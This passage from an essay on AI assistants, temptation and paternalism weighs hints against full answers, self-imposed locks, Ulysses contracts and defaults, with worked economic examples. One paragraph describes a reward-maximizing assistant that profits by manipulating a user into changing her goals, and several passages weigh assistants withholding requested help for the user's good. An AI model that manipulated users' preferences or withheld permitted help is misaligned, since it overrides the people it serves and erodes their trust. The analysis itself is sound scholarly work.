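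Strict limits have drawbacks that the model leaves out. At a discount factor of 0.9, a lock leaves the researcher 0.20 better off in the period when she is learning. If there were a one-in-ten chance that she would urgently need the AI in that period, and going without it would leave her 2 worse off, the lock would have no average benefit. Exceptions reduce this loss, but they can also tempt the user.

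Limits can also be narrow. Our office worker may want to keep her French but be happy never to write another spreadsheet formula. An assistant could ask her during setup which kinds of work she wants to keep doing herself, then give hints for those and finished work for everything else. The question takes a minute, and she answers it when no email is waiting. She should be able to revise the list, preferably at a similar moment.

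Some people would not want a lock even if it worked. Cosmos Institute argues that temptation is in some respects good for autonomy, and that a person who resists without effort isn't exercising self-control. But in Fudenberg and Levine's formula, the effort of resisting only lowers utility. A student who wants to become someone who doesn't reach for the answer might prefer a weak limit that she has to keep by her own effort.

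### Whether people want such limits

Most evidence that people struggle with digital temptation comes from social media. Fudenberg and Levine cite Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who documented self-control problems in social-media use, partly by letting people limit their own future screen time. For AI, they cite Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers and Shaw and Nave's (2026) experiments on "cognitive surrender", in which users hand their reasoning to AI even when this harms their understanding or performance.

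The AI results fit the temptation model, but they fit another explanation about as well. People may delegate because they overestimate the AI or don't realize that they are learning less. Those people need information, which people who are tempted already have. Willingness to accept limits on their use of AI in advance would help distinguish the two groups, since only people who expect to be tempted have a reason to restrict themselves.

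None of the experiments on AI help described above offered participants that choice. The closest is the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, where participants lost points for asking for help, but the researchers decided how many.

A direct test would be simple. At the start of a course, researchers could offer students a lock that stops the assistant from giving full answers, grant it to a random half of those who ask for it, and test everyone without AI a month after the course ends. The share of students who ask would measure demand. Comparing those who got the lock with those who asked but didn't get it would show whether it works, because both groups wanted it.

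### Telling impulse from considered choice

Most users will never fill in a list or ask for a lock, so a system may have to infer their considered wishes from their behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this is hard even for a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl when the guest is hoping someone will take it away, though refilling would be right if the bowl had held salad.

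In their model, a user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each item, system 1 carries her on to the next with probability $p$, before system 2 can object. Otherwise system 2 decides. It goes on getting value from the session with probability $q$ after each item, and once it is done, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also uses up time worth $W$ elsewhere. If a worthwhile item has an average value of $\bar v$, the definitions imply that

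$$\text{expected items}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{net value}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each expression covers the items she values, and the second covers those that she sees only because system 1 kept going. With $W$ at 1 and $\bar v$ at 1.5, four invented feeds compare as follows:

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Items she values | Net value |
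|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| More satisfying | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Most tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 if she came | 10 | −4, so she stays away |

The second and third feeds produce visits of the same length, but one is worth more than five times as much to her as the other. A platform that compared them by session length would find no difference. If it kept making the feed more tempting, engagement would rise until she quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going cold turkey.

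They argue that even a small amount of additional data can help. In the table, she would say in a survey about randomly chosen items that she valued 71% of them on the second feed and 93% on the third. An assistant could similarly ask a user the next morning about a few of the answers it gave her, and whether she would rather have had a hint. If it asked at the time, she would answer under the influence of the desire Watson warned about.

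Other researchers try to infer users' considered preferences from their behavior. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), which *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites, aims to separate utility from engagement with temporal point processes, which are statistical models of when events happen. Timing is a sensible signal to use if Kleinberg and colleagues are right that system 2 decides whether a user comes back. The equivalent for an assistant would be to give more weight to choices users make ahead of time, such as enrolling in a course or turning on study mode, than to a request they make in the middle of a hard problem.

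This would still depend on a judgment that can't be made from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, a step Watson questioned in Frankfurt's work. They also caution that appealing to system 1 doesn't always make people worse off. A tired worker who quickly decides to take the translation and go home to her children may have chosen well.

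A system could also learn by offering several options at once. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds, in theory and simulation, that optimizing for engagement can leave users with much less value than they could have had. It proposes showing riskier items, which a user might value highly, alongside popular ones. A sufficiently patient platform that does this achieves nearly the best possible utility and engagement together, without measuring utility. An assistant could similarly offer a hint next to the full answer and see which one the user picks.

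But that menu keeps the answer within a tempted user's reach, which is why the AI left her worse off in Fudenberg and Levine's model even when she didn't use it. Her choice would also show only which desire was stronger at that moment. The assistant would learn more, and tempt her less, by offering the same choice on Sunday for all of Monday's problems at once.

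## Specifying long-run welfare without paternalism

An assistant that gives the student hints on Monday because she asked for them on Sunday is keeping an agreement with her. If she never asked, and the developers simply think that answers are bad for her, she can object that they are treating her like a child. Philosophers call this paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says that one person acts paternalistically toward another when three conditions hold:

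1. He interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. He does so without her consent.
3. He does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to apply. Lying clearly interferes, and so does imposing conditions on someone. But suppose a father thinks one of his children is bad with money and leaves her share to a sibling to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to it, so it is hard to say what he interfered with. A company could similarly argue that nobody has a right to its translations, and that a user who gets hints instead can go elsewhere. This is a fair defense of an assistant that openly offers hints, but not of one that pretends it can't translate an email or deliberately translates it badly.

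The third condition excludes some cases that look similar. For example, Noti and colleagues' algorithm makes a doctor practice on a test she misreads. This isn't paternalistic toward her, because the practice is for the sake of her later patients.

Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is justified. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines the soft view as allowing interference only with choices that are not substantially voluntary. Joel Feinberg's version allows others to inform a person or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but requires them to respect her voluntary choice. An assistant that followed Feinberg's version could warn a user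 once that he might lose his French if it translates for him for a year, and would then translate.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects only the means people choose to reach their ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends too. Judging by the Turkish mathematics experiment, a student who copies answers to prepare for an exam has probably chosen bad means, but one who doesn't care about mathematics hasn't made that mistake.

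### When an objective is paternalistic

These definitions concern acts, but developers also need to apply them to training objectives. A natural extension is that an objective is paternalistic when it gives weight, for the user's own good, to a skill or preference that the user doesn't value and hasn't agreed to.

Take two office workers in the position of the one at the start. Ruth wants to keep her French, and Omar doesn't care about his. With the earlier figures, a year of translations is worth $50+0.3w$ to each of them and a year of hints $45+0.8w$, where $w$ is the value he or she puts on skill:

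| | $w$ | Year of translations | Year of hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 50 + 6 = 56 | 45 + 16 = 61 |
| Omar | 0 | 50 | 45 |

An assistant trained with $w=20$ for everyone gives Omar hints, so he loses 5 points for the sake of skill he doesn't want. With $w=5$ it would still translate for him, so the paternalistic weight would do no harm. But if he lost only 2 points a year from hints, the assistant would give them, because the extra skill would count for 2.5.

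Ruth loses 5 points with an assistant trained with $w=0$. This isn't paternalism, because nobody is overriding her for her own good, but it leaves her as badly off as the other objective leaves Omar. A designer who only wanted to avoid paternalism could set every such weight to zero and leave Ruth worse off.

### Four specifications, two users

The designer therefore needs a way to specify welfare that treats Ruth and Omar differently. Four candidates are available:

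| Specification | Ruth, who wants to keep French | Omar, who doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reported later | Can approve of translations once she has stopped caring | Usually right |
| What the user would endorse on reflection | Usually right | Can attribute the designers' values to him |
| Preserved ability and options | Right | Gives him hints he doesn't want |
| Declared goals, with a right to revise them | Right only if she declares the goal | Right |

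Later satisfaction can fail as a guide for Omar too. Suppose the assistant gives him hints for a year and he comes to enjoy reading French. He will then report that he is satisfied, as he would have after a year of translations, so the designer can't use the reports to decide which year to give him. The timing of the survey matters as well. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point to evidence that people's judgments of their life satisfaction depend on what they are currently thinking about. Ruth might rate the same year differently the day after the meeting in Lyon.

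Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. This standard handles Ruth and Omar well as long as Ruth has said she wants to improve. But Anthropic also makes an exception where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest, and that requires guessing what the person would endorse on reflection. Designers may assume that reflection makes people patient and fond of learning. They would then conclude that Omar would want to keep his French, and the assistant would give him hints whether or not they were right. The same document tells Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and to avoid paternalism,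 which should limit such guesses.

Preserving abilities is the most protective of the four, especially if the designer measures empowerment without the assistant. Its defenders could say that it restricts people a little now so that they are freer later. Dworkin reports an argument of this kind in Mill, who opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery. The argument is weak for a skill like French, since Omar can live freely without French. It is stronger for abilities that other choices depend on, such as recognizing when the assistant is wrong or managing without it for a week.

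Declared goals give the right result for both workers if Ruth adds French to a list of skills and Omar leaves his list empty. But if Ruth skips the setup page, the assistant can't distinguish her from Omar. She may also leave French off because she doesn't know that relying on translations could weaken her French.

### Are there true preferences to find?

Economists have had a similar argument about nudges, such as a change of default. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler say a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts the cases into three groups.

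In the easiest cases, people already know what they want. Edna, a professor, wants to join her university's retirement plan but never gets around to it, and she is glad when the university enrolls her automatically. In a second group of cases, people have trouble with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic warnings on the packet help him quit.

In the third group, the nudge produces the preference. Mary was enrolled in a cheap health plan by default and prefers it to the others, but she would have preferred an expensive plan if that had been the default. Planners can use her judgment to rule out any plan she would dislike afterward, but not to choose between these two. Sunstein concludes that they must then look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Ruth resembles Edna or Ted, while someone who has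 never thought about French resembles Mary.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by choices alone, without asking what lies behind them. They let $C(X,d)$ stand for the options a person is willing to choose from a set $X$ under conditions $d$, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Roughly, $x$ is better for her than $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

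$$x\,P^*\,y\iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every }(X,d)\in G\text{ in which } X \text{ contains both.}$$

Here $G$ is the set of choice situations that count. Omar picks translations whenever he has the choice, so translations are better for him. Ruth picks hints on Sunday for Monday's email, then picks a translation on Monday, so neither option ranks above the other. Like unambiguous desirability, the rule never contradicts a consistent person's choices, but it leaves many hard cases unresolved.

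A designer can get a ranking for Ruth by excluding some of her choices from $G$. Bernheim and Rangel explain that some people would trust the earlier choice because it is at a distance from the temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. They say choices can't settle which to trust, though they allow designers to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser.

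Their framework does clear up one confusion about skill. They treat a condition as part of the option if it would stay the same when someone else made the choice for Ruth. Her French skill when an email arrives is such a condition, so reading at a skill of 0.3 is a different option from reading at 0.8. If she asks for translations after her French has faded, she hasn't contradicted her earlier choice of hints, and a system would be wrong to record a change of mind.

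The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people always have a true preference to find. With Infante and Lecouteux, he criticizes attempts to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In one experiment they discuss, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but nothing shows which price is mistaken. In another, workers ordering a snack for the following week were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they ordered in the late afternoon than after lunch. Infante and colleagues argue that looking for the true choice in such cases assumes that a perfectly rational agent is hidden inside the person, an assumption with no psychological basis.

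In *"Better off, as judged by themselves"*, his reply, Sugden (2017) adds that a person's own judgment can't break the tie if it also depends on the context. Sunstein's example is a patient who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses the benefits. If he reads about the risks just before surgery, he may wish he had refused. Similarly, Ruth may sincerely favor hints when she thinks about Lyon and translations when she thinks about her inbox. On Sugden's view, there may be no further fact about which she really prefers.

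The objection has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake. Part of the French case is similar. If Ruth wants to keep her French and believes that reading translations will do it, an assistant can correct her without guessing at anything hidden. *The Econ within or the Econ above*, a more recent defense of reconstructed preferences, argues that they don't require an inner rational agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reached them. This may well answer the psychological objection, but it would not by itself settle what Ruth should do, since she could make her attitudes consistent by giving up either French or translations.

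Sugden and Sunstein agree that a person like Ted, who keeps wanting one thing but is tempted by another, can be better off by his own judgment after a nudge. They disagree about how common he is. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden replies that "any issue" is an easy standard to meet, and that the survey question nudged people by opening with the words "Many people believe". He would rather count how many people use tools that restrict them. He cites a news report about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, who used a button to lock themselves out of their accounts about 3,000 times a week. That is about 0.1% of users each week, or at most 6% in a year. So at least some people want to restrict themselves, though gambling may not be a good guide to homework or email.

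### What a good assistant would do

If neither choices nor reflection reliably reveals a preference to maximize, a designer could train the assistant to meet a standard for good assistance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes this for general-purpose assistants. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is better. It recognizes that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. The paper argues that much current training already works this way, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally want it.

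This standard works for Ruth if the assistant knows about her French. The assistant can offer her hints on a busy Monday because her request conflicts with something she values, without calculating how much each is worth. Omar doesn't share that value, so a good assistant translates for him. The standard is less helpful with someone who has said nothing, because the designer still has to know whether the user wants a translator, who would do the translation, or a tutor, who wouldn't. The paper leaves the content of the role for society to decide, and Anthropic's constitution is one company's attempt to write it down.

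A later paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, accepts that raters' judgments concern norms and don't record users' preferences, but objects that these judgments, like recorded preferences, stay fixed once developers have collected them. A standard of good assistance would have the same problem. Raters may think it fussy to offer hints one year, then think it negligent not to offer them a few years later, after many people have lost skills they wanted.

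### Can an instruction bind a later self?

Ruth might want more than a reminder. She could tell the assistant to refuse translations even when she begs for them, as Alice did with fast food. In medicine, this is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* describes how people with severe episodic illness use these contracts to tell clinicians to overrule them if they refuse treatment in a future episode. Bell, in *Thwarting the diseased will*, notes that these contracts differ from other advance directives because they are meant to defeat a future wish rather than carry one out.

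The usual justification for such contracts is that the person expects her judgment to be impaired. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects them for people who receive animal organs, because those patients don't expect this. Ruth doesn't either, since on Monday she is busy, and perhaps tempted, but fully able to decide how to read an email.

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that contracts for these patients usually apply even when the patient is likely to be legally competent. Such contracts need a different justification. *Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that an earlier instruction has authority only insofar as it expresses the person's enduring values better than her later request does. On this test, Ruth's instruction can bind her on a Monday when she still cares about French and merely wants to go home, but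 it loses its authority if she has really stopped caring.

The test is hard to apply to an assistant because the assistant may have caused the change. If a year of smooth translations made Ruth indifferent, the assistant has released itself from her instruction. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, gives designers a reason not to ignore every change of mind that the system helped to bring about. It considers people who agree to have an implant removed at the end of a trial but then want to keep it. Living with the device changed their preferences, but the paper argues that this alone doesn't make them less autonomous. If they are competent, what they want now should ordinarily carry substantial weight.

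Ruth, too, should probably be able to cancel her instruction, though perhaps only from the next morning, as with the delay suggested for study mode. Until then, the assistant could remind her of the reason she gave and still help with urgent emails. An absolute refusal would be hard to justify for a skill like French, and she could get around it by pasting the email into another tool.

### Consent, reversal and defaults

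Dworkin's second condition for paternalism is not met when the user consents. If Ruth asks for hints, an assistant that gives them is no more paternalistic than a tutor she hired. Sunstein, however, calls a GPS device paternalistic about means, because it is meant to identify the best route better than the driver can. Sugden answers that if all hired expertise counts as paternalism, even a gardener's, the word loses any useful meaning. His usage fits an assistant better, because it separates a skill goal that Ruth chose from the same goal imposed on Omar.

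Her consent means little unless she knows what she is giving up. The assistant could tell her that hints will take her perhaps ten extra minutes a day, and that it is offering them because she listed French. This openness need not make the hints less effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work. The encyclopedia also suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if discovering it would lead her to reject it and so stop it from working. Omar would reject unexplained hints. The other side of the trade-off is harder to describe honestly, because no experiment has yet measured how much weaker a year of translations leaves a user's French, and a precise figure would be made up.

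An easily changed setting protects Omar more than Ruth. If Omar gets hints by mistake, he notices with the first email and, at 0.1 points a week, has lost almost nothing by the time he changes the setting. If Ruth gets translations by mistake, she may not notice until Lyon, and changing the setting then won't restore her French. A designer should therefore consider how quickly a user would notice a wrong setting and how much of its effect she could undo, as well as how easy the switch is to find.

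If users can revise their goals, the assistant can also influence those revisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* shows that a system that maximizes total reward over time, with each reward based on the user's instructions at that moment, gains by steering her toward instructions that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 0.9 a week for good hints while French is on Ruth's list, and 1 a week for good translations once it is off. The earlier it talks her out of French, the more reward it receives over a year. The paper suggests making the system indifferent between futures in which the user's instructions differ, so that it follows her instructions but has no incentive to change them. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

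Giving people the full help they request also affects their skills and preferences, so a developer can't avoid these questions by making it the default. The standard illustration is Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria. The director has to put the food somewhere, and customers tend to take what is in front of them. She can't just give them what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts it. Similarly, an assistant that always translates will probably leave its users with less French than one that gives hints, and perhaps with less interest in French.

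This argument means that a developer can't defend full help merely by calling it neutral. It doesn't show that every default is paternalistic, though Sunstein and Thaler sometimes suggest this. A company that chooses translations because they sell isn't acting for the user's good, and a default doesn't interfere much with anyone who knows about it and can change it in a moment. A positive default value of $w$ is a nudge if Omar can set it to zero, but a fixed positive value is paternalism in the ordinary sense.

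One way to choose a default is to compare the average losses. Suppose 30% of users are like Ruth, the rest are like Omar, and nobody changes the setting. Translating for everyone loses 5 points for each Ruth, or 1.5 per user on average. Giving everyone hints loses 3.5 per user. Asking each user once takes a minute, and even if one answer in five were wrong, the average loss would be 1 point. Asking is therefore the best of the three here, unless the assistant asks about every skill a user has. It could ask only about skills that the user already has and is about to stop using.

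The wording of the question matters too, as Sugden's complaint about the self-control survey suggests. Most people would probably agree that they want to keep their skills sharp, and many of them would also agree that they want to save ten minutes a day. Ruth's answer is useful only if the assistant asks about both in the same question.
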